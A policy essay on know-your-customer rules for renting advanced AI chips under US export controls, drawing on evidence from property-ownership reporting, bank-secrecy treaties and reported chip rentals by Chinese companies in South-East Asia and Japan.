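| Final user | Its own staff and work | Supplies its details if foreign | No separate duty in BIS's explanation |

The 2024 proposal would have put a duty on resellers, the businesses most likely to know the user. A foreign reseller would also have had to report to BIS within 15 days of learning that a customer was training a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. But the proposal covered only US providers and resellers of their services, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian operator renting out its own chips.

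Section 744.24 covers the Malaysian operator's chips but covers resellers less fully. If only Alder knows about a customer headquartered in China, the operator may lack the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. Alder has that knowledge, but it can argue that it has not transferred a chip if it has never owned or possessed one. BIS refers to the owner or operator of a data centre or an "other party making the transfer", which could include Alder. The export regulations also penalise helping others to violate them. But a reseller shouldn't have to infer its main duty from this wording. BIS could settle the question when it revises the rule after the comment period.

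A cloud tenant can resell computing capacity without the operator noticing. A reseller may open accounts in its own name and hand them to its customers, so the operator sees one busy tenant instead of twenty. If the tenant rents whole machines and manages them itself, the operator has less reason to check who logs in. The building's landlord sees only the electricity bills and the engineers who come to repair the equipment. None of this is improper, and many companies don't want their cloud supplier to know who their customers are.

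### Recent cases

Press reports describe several such chains. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Aivres, a Californian server company, had sold about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for around $100 million. The intended user was INF Tech, an AI company based in Shanghai. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, together they would total about 36 million TPP, three times the threshold in § 744.24.

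Nobody appears to have hidden INF Tech from Indosat, and the arrangement seems to have been lawful at the time, so better identity checks would not have stopped it. The rule now requires a licence for such arrangements, and an operator in Indosat's position would easily know that it needed one.

That June, the newspaper had reported that a Chinese company rented around 300 servers in Malaysia through a subsidiary in Singapore. The data centre's operator later asked the customer to sign through a Malaysian company instead, so it registered one with three Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The operator apparently knew who its customer was, but because of its request, an auditor who read only the contract would have seen a local tenant.

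Marketplaces can let customers rent compute without giving even a misleading name. In August 2024, the Journal described a Shanghai start-up that had used hundreds of servers with H100 chips in California under an automated contract that kept the parties anonymous. Section 744.24 does not seem to cover data centres in the United States, so it would not prevent a similar arrangement today.

These reports cover a few cases that journalists found, and they do not show how common such arrangements are among small GPU clouds. In two of the three chains, an operator knew about the Chinese user. It matters whether operators usually know, because a knowledge standard works fairly well against those that do but badly against those that have left the question to a reseller.

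### Making the chain carry the answer

The most direct remedy is to make resellers pass their customers' details to the operator. Mossack Fonseca's experience suggests that they should do this before the operator switches on the chips, since they may fail to keep a promise to supply the details later. Resellers would object that the operator could use the list to take their customers. This objection is serious because the list may be a small reseller's main asset.

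A rule could limit the damage by covering only large customers and by letting resellers send the details to BIS, or to a separate compliance office whose records the operator's sales staff cannot see. Egan and Heim also recommend guidance on how providers can share information about risks without breaking US antitrust law. Without that guidance, lawyers may advise operators and resellers to share as little as possible.

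Passing on data will not help if the data is false, so the operator also needs a reason to test it. FATF's standard for banks deals with this by leaving the bank responsible. A bank may rely on another firm's customer check if that firm is itself under supervision, but it must obtain the customer's information immediately and answers for any failure in the check. (Lawyers and title insurers raise a similar question in property sales, where each may assume that the other has checked the buyer.)

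Applied to compute, this principle would prevent the operator from relying on Alder's promise alone. It would go further than the knowledge standard in § 744.24. Liability would probably make some operators drop small resellers, including honest ones. It also may not make checks effective. *Banking Bad?* found that banks treated risky and harmless companies almost alike, even though banks are already liable for their checks. Operators should therefore remain liable, but the rule should also specify what they have to ask.

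Requiring consent for large sublets would be easier to operate. A contract could bar a tenant from giving any one customer more than a set amount of compute until the operator approved that customer. With a limit of 100 H100s, Alder could serve small businesses freely but would have to name the software company before giving it 800. The operator could then ask who the software company's users were, as it would for a direct customer.

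The consent rule would make a secret sublet a breach of contract, so an operator that became suspicious could cut Alder off without first proving that the user was barred. The rule would not help the operator detect the sublet. Alder could still divide the 800 chips among several customers with the same hidden user, so the limit should apply to the combined orders of customers under common control and to combined orders for the same project. The limit should also be well below the licensing threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, because a provider that learns of a customer only at that threshold has no time to investigate.

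A government register of resellers would address the more basic problem of finding them. *Global Shell Games* had to find its agents through Google searches because many countries had no list of them, and BIS would face a similar difficulty if it wanted to inspect compute resellers. A register would also give operators a simple rule against supplying large volumes to unregistered resellers.

The Seychelles evidence suggests that registration works best for customers an agent meets itself, and less well when the agent relies on others. Registered resellers should therefore have to record the final user of every large order, and BIS should inspect those records. Registering every business that resells a little computing time would be expensive and pointless. A volume threshold would exempt web-hosting firms and student projects but could still cover marketplaces, whether they call themselves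 sellers or introducers.

In January 2026, BIS published a condition in the Federal Register that requires recipients of certain chips in China to screen remote users. BIS could also extend this condition to chip sales to operators elsewhere and require those operators to impose the same duty on every reseller below them. It would still need a way to find out whether they complied.

BIS could adapt the experiments by commissioning test orders from invented customers, some with an obvious link to a barred institute and some without, and comparing how resellers respond. Inspecting files shows what a reseller recorded about customers it accepted, while a test order also shows what it asks when it doesn't know it is being inspected. An order for 1,000 chips would take more preparation than an email about a shell company, since a careful reseller would expect accounts, references and an engineer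 who could discuss the work. But BIS would not need thousands of tests, and a reseller that offered the chips without asking for any of these would fail before BIS had to supply them.

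## What happened when property buyers had to name their owners

A customer who doesn't want to say who will use the chips can look for a seller that doesn't have to ask. It is hard to predict how many would, but the American housing market offers some evidence. From 2016, companies that bought expensive homes without a mortgage in certain counties had to name their beneficial owners. Researchers could compare them with companies that bought elsewhere or paid less, which the rule didn't cover.

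### A gap for cash buyers

Congress tightened the rules against money laundering in the PATRIOT Act of 2001, but property sales remained exempt, allegedly after heavy lobbying by the industry. As the economists Sean Hundtofte and Ville Rantala explain in ProMarket (2018), someone who deposits $1 million in an American bank has to prove their identity and may have to explain where the money came from. The same person could set up a company to buy a $1 million house without ever becoming a bank's customer, and the public records would show only the company's name.

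When a company bought property with a mortgage, the lender had to find out who owned the company. The concern was therefore with "all-cash" purchases, made without a loan. Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, estimate that companies buying this way accounted for around 40 percent of home sales above $100 million in the counties that FinCEN later targeted.

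FinCEN announced its first two Geographic Targeting Orders (GTOs) on 13 January 2016. From 1 March, when a company bought a home without a loan for over $1 million in Miami-Dade County or over $3 million in Manhattan, title insurers had to identify everyone who owned more than 25 percent of the company. Title insurance protects a buyer if somebody else turns out to have a claim to the property. FinCEN chose these insurers because it already had authority over them and nearly every buyer uses one, although cash buyers may not. The reports went to FinCEN and law enforcement and were not public.

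FinCEN added 12 counties in August 2016. By November 2018 the orders covered 22 counties, with the same $300,000 threshold in each. The country has about 3,000 counties, but these 22 accounted for more than 40 percent of all-cash company purchases in 2015.

The first orders covered banknotes and cashier's, certified and traveller's cheques, but not wire transfers, an important payment method. A company that paid by wire therefore did not have to name its owner. FinCEN added personal and business cheques in August 2016, wire transfers later, and virtual currencies in November 2018.

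### Two studies of the same sales

*Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets* (Hundtofte and Rantala, 2018) compares all-cash home purchases by companies in the weeks before and after the first orders took effect. It uses sales records gathered by the property website Zillow for 17 states and Washington, DC. Its method, regression discontinuity, fits one trend to the weeks before a change and another to the weeks after, then measures the jump between the two.

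In ProMarket, they reported that weekly dollar volume fell by 66 percent, or $45 billion a year, while their paper gives the fall as approximately 70 percent. Purchases also fell in counties that the orders did not cover, which they attributed to fear of further regulation. If they were right, a rule that applied in a few places could deter hidden buyers nationwide, and rule-makers would have little reason to worry about partial coverage.

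Collin and colleagues used the same Zillow data over a longer period and found almost no effect. They compared 18 targeted counties with more than 200 others between 2015 and 2019. All-cash company purchases in the targeted counties fell by about 4 percent relative to the others, but the margin of error ran from an 18 percent fall to a 12 percent rise. They repeated the analysis with 144 combinations of methods and samples, and only four gave a statistically significant result.

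Both findings could be true, because comparing counties cannot detect a fall that happens everywhere at once. The disagreement is therefore about whether there was a nationwide fall, and the answer depends on how each team identified companies in the data.

Hundtofte and Rantala relied on a two-letter code for the type of buyer, such as a company, trust or individual, and left out sales where the code was blank. According to Collin and colleagues, it was blank for 46 percent of company buyers between 2015 and 2019, but for less than 1 percent of individuals. The blanks also became much more common during 2016, just as the orders began. Suppose companies buy 100 homes a month in some county, and the code is blank for 10 of them at first and for 60 a year later. A researcher who drops the blanks will count 90 purchases and then 40, a fall of 56 percent, even though companies still buy 100 homes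 a month.

Collin and colleagues instead searched the buyers' names for words such as "LLC", which identifies companies even when the code is missing. They also extended Hundtofte and Rantala's graph to the end of 2019. Purchases returned to their earlier level while the orders were still in force, as expected if the fall came from missing codes. Buyers do not seem to have left the code out to hide anything, since it was missing even more often for sellers, who had nothing to report.

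This explanation is convincing. Hundtofte and Rantala got the same result in a larger set of states, but they used the same code, so the check could not have exposed the problem. A real fall of two-thirds is also hard to believe because buyers could have stayed anonymous simply by using a wire transfer.

Some of their evidence does not depend on the code, including their estimate that prices in the top third of the market in targeted counties grew 4 to 5 percent less than expected in the following year. Collin and colleagues also looked at Zillow's price index, using a different method, and found falls of less than 1 percent that faded within months and affected cheap homes as much as expensive ones. Collin and colleagues did find a drop in company purchases in Miami-Dade after the first announcement. But purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders did not affect, fell similarly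 there, so the Miami market may just have cooled.

### Why few buyers tried to get around the orders

Both teams looked for buyers who had changed their behaviour to avoid naming an owner.

| Way around the orders | Hundtofte and Rantala | Collin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Buying in another county | No clear shift to neighbouring counties | No significant fall in targeted counties relative to others |
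| Buying through a trust | No clear shift, apart from a temporary one in untargeted counties | No increase |
| Taking out a mortgage | Not reported | No increase in number, but a higher dollar value from banks that regulators had penalised |
| Going without title insurance | No clear shift, apart from a temporary one in untargeted counties | No increase in the six counties with usable data |
| Paying less than the threshold | No clear sign of buyers choosing several cheaper homes | No cluster of sales just below the threshold |
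| Paying cash in an individual's name | Small increase | Not among their tests for evasion |

Company purchases hardly changed, so it seems more likely that buyers saw no need to avoid the orders than that the orders drove hidden owners out of the market.

New York charges a 1 percent tax on homes that sell for $1 million or more, and Collin and colleagues found an obvious cluster of sales just below that price, evidently because buyers and sellers wanted to save $10,000. The researchers found no such cluster below any of FinCEN's five thresholds. Most companies that buy homes presumably have nothing to hide, so a few secretive buyers might not produce a visible cluster. Still, there is no sign that buyers in general cared as much about avoiding a report to FinCEN as about avoiding the tax.

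A hidden owner can ask a relative or a hired nominee to buy the home as an individual, which takes the purchase outside an order aimed at companies. This is the most worrying gap in these tests, and it appears in the last row of the table. Hundtofte and Rantala acknowledge that the extra individual buyers might be former shell-company buyers or unconnected people taking their place.

Collin and colleagues attribute the lack of deterrence mainly to weak enforcement. FinCEN had received 23,659 reports by August 2019, but the team counted at least 26,415 purchases that title companies should have reported, excluding three Texas counties where sale prices are not public. They also cite a 2020 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. The review found that FinCEN had examined only one of the 29 title companies that filed reports, and had taken more than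 two years to start contacting law enforcement agencies systematically about the data. The orders gave no clear way to check whether the person named was the real owner. As of 2020, officials knew of no property that the government had seized because of a report.

Another possibility is that too few hidden owners were buying homes for their departure to affect the totals. Collin and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because 37 percent of the reports named somebody who had already appeared in a bank's suspicious activity report. But banks report many innocent transfers to protect themselves, so this evidence is weaker than it sounds. The FBI connected nearly 7 percent of the reports, perhaps 1,600, to its own cases, which is better evidence.

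The FBI's matches suggest that a reporting rule can give investigators leads even if it deters nobody. A similar rule for compute would help governments learn of large training runs. It would do much less to keep barred parties away from the chips, because if nobody reads a report for two years, a three-month rental will have ended long before then.

### Britain's register of foreign owners

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Britain introduced a much broader rule. Foreign companies that own property there must name their ultimate owners in the Register of Overseas Entities, which Companies House runs and anyone can search. The rule has no price threshold, applies nationwide and covers many existing owners as well as new buyers. A foreign company that has not registered generally cannot be recorded as the legal owner of property it buys.

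*The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) compares purchases by companies from tax havens with purchases by other foreign companies, before and after the announcement. Both groups had to register, but owners who had chosen a haven for its secrecy had more to lose from being named. Purchases by haven companies fell relative to the others. The researchers regard this as consistent with transparency making illicit investment less attractive.

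The same three researchers found an effect in Britain after finding none in the United States. One plausible reason is that an unregistered company in Britain risks not getting legal title to the property, whereas a buyer in Miami got the house whether or not anyone examined the report. Publication may also have mattered, since journalists can search the British register.

The war complicates the comparison because Britain was sanctioning wealthy Russians at the same time, and some of them might have stopped buying anyway. The decline persisted when Collin and colleagues left out some of the havens, but sanctions could have made secretive buyers more cautious wherever their companies were registered.

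A relative fall also doesn't show where the missing buyers went. Some may have given up on British property. Others may have bought through a company from a country that is not a tax haven. That would lower purchases by tax-haven companies and raise purchases by companies from elsewhere, making the law look more effective than it was. A buyer could also set up a British company, which is covered by the rules on people with significant control instead of this register.

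Trusts left another gap in the register. A foreign company held through a trust had to send the trust's details to Companies House, but the law at first kept those details from the public. A company could therefore comply fully while its public entry named only a professional trustee and not the people who benefited from the property.

Brookings' *The impact of Treasury's pilot program on stemming the tide of dirty money into US real estate*, an article by the researchers about their American study, argues that people move illicit money elsewhere when "the threat of reporting and follow-up is real". If so, displacement is partly a sign that a rule has started to work. The American orders had many gaps, but buyers had little reason to use them, so the results cannot show that gaps in a stricter rule would be harmless.

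### The nationwide American rule

In 2024 FinCEN responded to the gaps by adopting a permanent, nationwide rule that required reports on most mortgage-free transfers of homes to companies and trusts. According to Dinsmore's *Texas Federal Court Vacates Nationwide Real Estate Reporting Rule*, a law firm's summary, the rule had no minimum price and no list of targeted areas. It would therefore have ended most of the distinctions in the earlier orders, including the exemption for trusts.

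The rule was due to start on 1 December 2025, but FinCEN postponed it to 1 March 2026. To cover the delay, FinCEN renewed the targeting orders until 28 February, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN renews residential real estate geographic targeting orders* (2025).

Title companies challenged the rule in several courts, with conflicting results. A federal court in Florida upheld it in February 2026. On 19 March, less than three weeks after reporting began, a court in Texas cancelled it nationwide. Katten's *How Courts Are Clashing Over FinCEN Real Estate Rule* calls the Texas decision the most consequential of these rulings. The Bank Secrecy Act lets FinCEN require reports of suspicious transactions, and NCBarBlog's *Return to the Vault* explains that the Texas court did not think FinCEN had shown that home purchases without a mortgage are suspicious as a category.

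Both losing sides appealed. Fidelity National Financial, a large title insurer, appealed the Florida ruling on 17 April, according to *Fidelity Appeals FinCEN Ruling as Legal Fight Over Real Estate Reporting Rule* (2026) by ALTA, the title insurers' trade association. The government appealed the Texas ruling on 11 May, according to Adams and Reese's *Notice of Appeal Filed Following Vacatur of FinCEN Residential Real Estate Transfers Rule* (2026). Neither appeals court seems to have decided yet. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Fidelity National Financial Inc. v. Bessent* (2026) lists the Florida case as pending and records that the Chamber filed a brief against the rule in August.

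Nobody has to file reports under the rule while the Texas order stands, and Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule* adds that failing to file creates no liability during that time. Even if the government wins its appeal, companies will not have to report the purchases they missed, so those owners will stay unrecorded. Unless FinCEN has renewed the old orders since February, even Miami and Manhattan now have less coverage than before the nationwide rule.

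A rule requiring providers to report every large compute order could face a similar challenge, since most such orders are lawful. But export control law differs from the Bank Secrecy Act, so a court might give Commerce more discretion. Congress could remove much of the doubt by explicitly authorising the reports.

### Where the compute rules stop

The compute rules have at least five boundaries that a customer might cross. The table covers Commerce's 2024 proposal and the rules on advanced chips. The last column is a judgement that assumes providers enforce the rules.

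| Boundary | Where the rules draw it | What a customer would have to change | Likely effect on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's nationality or location | The 2024 proposal covered US providers and their foreign resellers; § 744.24 covers data centres outside the United States | The data centre | Moves it |
| Customer's nationality | The 2024 proposal covered foreign customers and owners; § 744.24 covers headquarters or an ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau | The company that signs, or its owners on paper | Moves it on paper, with the same user |
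| Form of contract | Different duties for buying, renting and reselling | The contract | Moves it |
| Size | More than 12,000,000 TPP under § 744.24 | The size of each order | Divides it |
| Type of chip | Advanced chips only | The hardware, at extra cost | Reduces it, and moves some of it |

Compute customers can probably move more easily than home buyers. An engineer who wants 1,000 H100s can use them in Norway or Virginia if the price and network are acceptable, while someone who wants a flat overlooking the sea in Miami won't settle for a similar one in Atlanta. So even if the American orders had been strict enough to drive home buyers away, the number who left would underestimate how many compute customers might relocate.

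A Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Malaysia because of § 744.24 has a reason to approach an operator in Virginia, which the section does not currently seem to cover. That would partly help the US government, which can demand records more easily from a company in Virginia than from one in Malaysia, though it first needs a reason to ask. If the United States closed this gap, demand could still move to countries with looser rules and enough chips.

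When customers could no longer buy chips, they rented them instead. Now that § 744.24 covers rentals, they could switch again, for example by buying a training service from a company that runs the chips itself. The rule should treat this as supplying compute if the customer decides what to train and keeps the model.

Changing the customer's nationality on paper is even easier, because nobody has to move a chip or an engineer. An American company with a nominee owner could have been enough to do this under the 2024 proposal. The best answer is to ask every large customer the same questions about its owners and users, whatever its nationality. American companies would object to the extra work, but few of them rent hundreds of advanced chips at once, and those that do should know who will use the chips.

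The New York tax suggests that cloud customers will also cluster below a size threshold if crossing it has a downside for them. How they might divide a training run to stay below it is both a technical and a legal question.

The boundary around chip types is the strongest of the five. A customer that switches to weaker chips needs more chips, more electricity and more engineering work to train the same model, so some customers will train a smaller model or give up. That is roughly the result a government wants if it is trying to keep advanced chips from a barred laboratory. But a big enough cluster of weaker chips could still produce a powerful model without triggering a report, so a rule meant to catch every large training run should count total operations on all types of chips.

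Cloud operators are also better placed to enforce such a rule than title insurers were, because a cash buyer can go without title insurance but a customer cannot use rented chips without the company that runs them. A rule that bars the operator from switching the chips on until it has identified the customer's owners and users would be similar to the British rule, under which an unregistered company cannot normally obtain legal title. The duty should apply to whoever runs the chips, whatever the form of contract.

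BIS will also need good data to tell whether demand has stopped or moved. The dispute over the American orders arose because one field in a commercial database began to go blank at the wrong time. BIS could avoid a similar dispute by asking operators for monthly figures on the compute they supplied to customers on both sides of each boundary, starting well before November 2026. Operators should be able to compile past figures from their invoices. The figures would have to cover data centres in the United States, orders below the threshold and sales through resellers, using the same definitions throughout. A fall in Chinese rentals in Malaysia would be much weaker evidence that demand had stopped if rentals by newly formed companies in Virginia rose by the same amount.

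## Secrecy jurisdictions and data centres abroad

A customer can avoid a provider's questions by putting the company at the top of its ownership chain in a foreign country that keeps owners' identities confidential, or by renting chips in one where US officials have little power to investigate.

### A parent company with no visible owner

Suppose Alder gives its provider an honest ownership chart that ends with Cedar Group, in a secrecy jurisdiction. If that jurisdiction has no central register, the only record of Cedar's owner may be in the files of the agent that formed the company, and many agents in the email experiments never asked. Other jurisdictions have a register but close it to the public. Singapore, for example, requires companies to file their controllers' names with the corporate registrar, which shares them with law enforcement agencies.

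Governments can ask each other for such records under treaties, but a cloud provider can't. These requests are usually part of a criminal investigation, and they are slow. A White House review group reported in 2013 that foreign requests to the United States for internet records took about ten months on average, while Alder wants its chips for only three months.

Secrecy laws protect an owner from other people's enquiries but rarely stop the owner from answering, so the provider can ask Cedar for proof of ownership. Cedar can usually get an official extract of its own register entry, or have its agent certify who owns it. If Cedar declines, the provider learns that the owner chose not to disclose their identity.

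### The European Union closes its registers to the public

For a few years, cloud providers could look up the owners of many European companies themselves. A 2018 EU directive required member states to let anyone see who owned a company, along with each owner's month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence.

The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022, in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*. The judges accepted that fighting money laundering could justify a serious intrusion into owners' privacy, but held that opening the data to everyone went further than necessary, because anyone could work out what a person had invested in and nobody could control downloaded copies. Luxembourg and the Netherlands suspended public access the same day, and other countries followed.

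The ruling left the registers in place, and officials and banks can still use them. The judges also accepted that journalists and campaign groups working on money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. A directive adopted in 2024 required member states to introduce, by July 2026, a general system of access for people with such an interest. The system covers people who are about to do business with a company and want to avoid links to money laundering, the crimes behind it or terrorist financing. A register normally has 12 working days to respond to a request.

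A cloud provider about to sign a contract with Alder would seem to qualify for access, but its purpose is to comply with an American export rule, and a registrar could reasonably reply that export control is a different subject. EU legislators could settle the matter by giving cloud providers access to ownership records for large compute orders. The privacy objection would be much weaker than it was in 2022, because a provider would see one customer's owners and would not publish them.

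### Two attempts to end bank secrecy

Governments have spent much more effort on hidden bank accounts than on hidden cloud customers, and economists have measured the results. At their April 2009 summit, G20 leaders threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange tax information. The havens signed more than 300 treaties that year, some with one another or with places such as Greenland and the Faroe Islands.

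Johannesen and Zucman (2014) tested the effect in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* by comparing cross-border bank deposits between pairs of countries that had signed a treaty and pairs that hadn't. A treaty between France and Switzerland, for instance, reduced French residents' deposits in Swiss banks by around 11 percent. Depositors brought little of this money home and mostly moved it to havens that had no treaty with their own country, so the total held offshore stayed about the same and the least cooperative havens gained customers.

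Even the 11 percent may exaggerate the effect, because the statistics assign an account to the country of its formal holder. If a Frenchman put his Swiss account in the name of a Panamanian company, the account would have disappeared from the French figures without any money moving.

Under these treaties, the French tax office could ask only about a particular taxpayer it already suspected, and bank secrecy had made it hard to suspect anyone. The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, removed the need for prior suspicion. Banks in more than 100 jurisdictions now identify their foreign customers and report those customers' balances and income every year to the local tax office, which sends the data to each customer's home country. If the account belongs to a company that does little except hold assets, the bank must also report the people who control the company.

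The results were much better. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024*, by Alstadsæter, Godar and colleagues at the EU Tax Observatory, estimates that offshore tax evasion by households fell by about two-thirds in less than ten years. Households still hold financial wealth equal to about 10 percent of world GDP in tax havens, but they can no longer count on hiding it. Only around a quarter of it now escapes tax, down from most of it before. Estimates of hidden wealth are rough, but a change this large is hard to explain as measurement error.

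Automatic exchange probably did better because it covered every account, did not depend on suspicion, and left few attractive places to move money. The United States, which never joined, was one of them. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found that the standard reduced deposits in offshore centres by a little over a tenth, and found signs that some of the money had gone to American banks. Some banks still report badly, and the standard does not cover property. Bomare and Le Guern Herry (2022) estimate that roughly a quarter of the money that left the havens went into real estate.

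### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad openly, so they didn't need a secrecy jurisdiction to do it. Alibaba and ByteDance began moving the training of their newest language models to Singapore and Malaysia in April 2025, when Washington tightened chip controls, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. That December, Tencent agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). The table adds the Indonesian and Malaysian projects used by INF Tech and ByteDance, and another for Tencent in Indonesia. The Tencent project comes from AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), which also summarises the Financial Times.

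| Customer | Location | Reported chips | Multiple of the § 744.24 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | 3 |
| Tencent | Indonesia | 6,000 GB300s | 8 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 B200s | 20 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | 47 |

The multiples count each chip as only one H100, so the true figures are higher.

Tan stresses that such rentals were neither secret nor illegal, and TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* presents the Malaysian project as evidence of what the rules allowed. Tan also doubts that individual renters matter much, because INF Tech's chips could adapt an advanced model but were orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. But that depends on how long INF Tech keeps the chips. A Blackwell chip does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so 2,300 of them could match a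 month's work by 20,000 H100s in about four months. That is much more computation than fine-tuning requires, though not enough to train one of today's leading models.

A dispute over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot, brought the rentals to officials' attention in the summer of 2026. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on Nvidia chips in Thailand to get around the export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that by early August BIS was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented chips overseas.

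*中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 about the growing legal risk of using computing power in Southeast Asia, said that renting it openly was not in itself a violation at the time. But the article said that using an offshore shell company to deceive the provider about the real controller could be a violation, because it might amount to conspiracy or a false statement. Several people in the industry told the reporters that Chinese companies commonly trained their models abroad and ran the finished ones at home.

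These cases are weak evidence of how often Chinese companies would hide behind shells to rent chips, because most had no reason to before 19 November. Since then, a company that used to sign in its own name has had to find a licensed operator, stay below the threshold, give up the chips or hide its identity.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Nobody has a reliable total for the US compute that China rents through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

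King's upper figure is an estimate of all the compute available for rent. It starts with the 20 million or so H100-equivalents that chip companies sold between 2022 and the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. King subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services, which leaves about 16 million. Subtracting the compute that cloud providers set aside for the leading American AI developers leaves 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's smaller customers lowers this to about 9 million. Chinese companies could have rented all of this only if nobody else had rented any.

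The lower figure adds up rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks it is probably close to the truth if the reports are accurate. Rentals on that scale would increase China's computing power by more than 60 percent. The deals for INF Tech, ByteDance and Tencent in Japan come to 53,300 chips, perhaps a fifth of the lower figure, so most of it must come from other deals. The figure could be too low because journalists miss deals, or too high because some of the reported capacity was still under construction.

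Other estimates are roughly similar. King cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that produced about 1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need for all purposes, and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who separately counted the supply reached nearly the same number. The author admits that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

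King knows of no provider that shares its own figure with the public or the US government. ChinaTalk argues in a companion analysis that Washington can't judge how well its controls work unless it can see into cloud companies' operations. That gives even opponents of a ban a good reason to support reporting, because a government deciding whether to restrict rentals should know whether they amount to 670,000 chips or several million.

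### American rules on foreign soil

US law does not normally govern whom a Malaysian company serves in Malaysia, but export controls can apply to the chips it uses. The foreign direct product rule extends these controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, wherever the goods are. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and bought by a Malaysian company is therefore still subject to US rules in Johor, and the company may need US permission before putting it to a new use. BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced chips when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster.

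Section 744.24 relies on this power to restrict rentals to Chinese companies anywhere outside the United States. The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries.

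The licence requirement for these countries does not apply to chips for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, as long as the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore expand a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Both still need a licence under § 744.24 to rent more than the threshold to a Chinese company.

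The exception favours companies with an American parent, so a hidden buyer could put a Delaware company with a nominee owner at the top of its ownership chain. Exporters' reports would help only if they identified the people who control the parent and BIS checked that information. The exception would be safer if it applied only to companies whose owners BIS had already verified. Large American cloud companies could easily pass that check.

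A list of countries has the same weakness as the treaties of 2009, because a buyer can go to a country that isn't on it. Tencent's Japanese deal shows that chips are available in other countries. Section 744.24 is closer to the Common Reporting Standard because its test is the same nearly everywhere, so moving a rental from Malaysia to Japan does not avoid it. The main country that both leave out is the United States. Tan suspects that Chinese companies already rent there too, but mostly prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States.

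BIS has limited ways to find out what happens inside a foreign data centre, because its officers need the host government's cooperation to inspect it. It can cut off an operator's future supply of chips, and it has warned governments as well as companies. Under the rule, countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

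### Singapore's position

Singapore has to manage this pressure more than most countries because so many chip sales are billed there. According to an article on 华尔街见闻, customers billed in Singapore account for about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but more than 99 percent of the hardware goes elsewhere.

AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026) reports that Singapore's government does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" but acts against people who break Singapore's own laws or behave dishonestly. After the November rule, a spokesperson added that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to get around other countries' laws (quoted in Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026).

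These statements are compatible. If a customer openly rents chips in a way that only US law prohibits, Singapore has no offence to prosecute. If the customer lies to its supplier about who will use the chips, that may be fraud under Singapore law, and the authorities have charged several people in an unrelated chip case. This matters for the design of KYC because there may be no lie to prosecute if the provider never asks. When a provider requires a customer to state its owners and users in writing, a false answer can become a local crime, even in a country that has no interest in enforcing American export policy.

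Singapore's approach does little about a company that moves there openly. AsiaOne mentions "Singapore-washing", in which Chinese companies set up in the city to reduce the risks of US-China tension. Some have moved their management there and others have only a nominal office, which makes the headquarters test harder to apply.

Singapore's ministries said they were studying the new U.S. chip export rule and consulting affected companies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). By 18 November, Singapore and the United States had agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology, as CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reports.

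### The case against reaching abroad

Governments in South-East Asia can fairly object that the US is regulating businesses on their territory without their consent. Six months before the rule, Tan predicted that controls on foreign data centres would make host countries lose revenue and relationships, and cause friction with governments whose help the US needs. The exception for American companies makes this worse because it gives US providers an advantage over local ones. It does have a security rationale, since BIS can supervise Microsoft more easily than a firm in Jakarta.

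Contracted data-centre capacity in the Malaysian state of Johor grew from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2,300, and Tan notes that Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's compute in contracts of five to seven years. Operators signed these contracts when the rentals were lawful. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the rule could "snuff out" the region's data-centre boom. According to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, Nvidia has already told partners there that it is temporarily suspending shipments, which hurts even operators with no Chinese customers.

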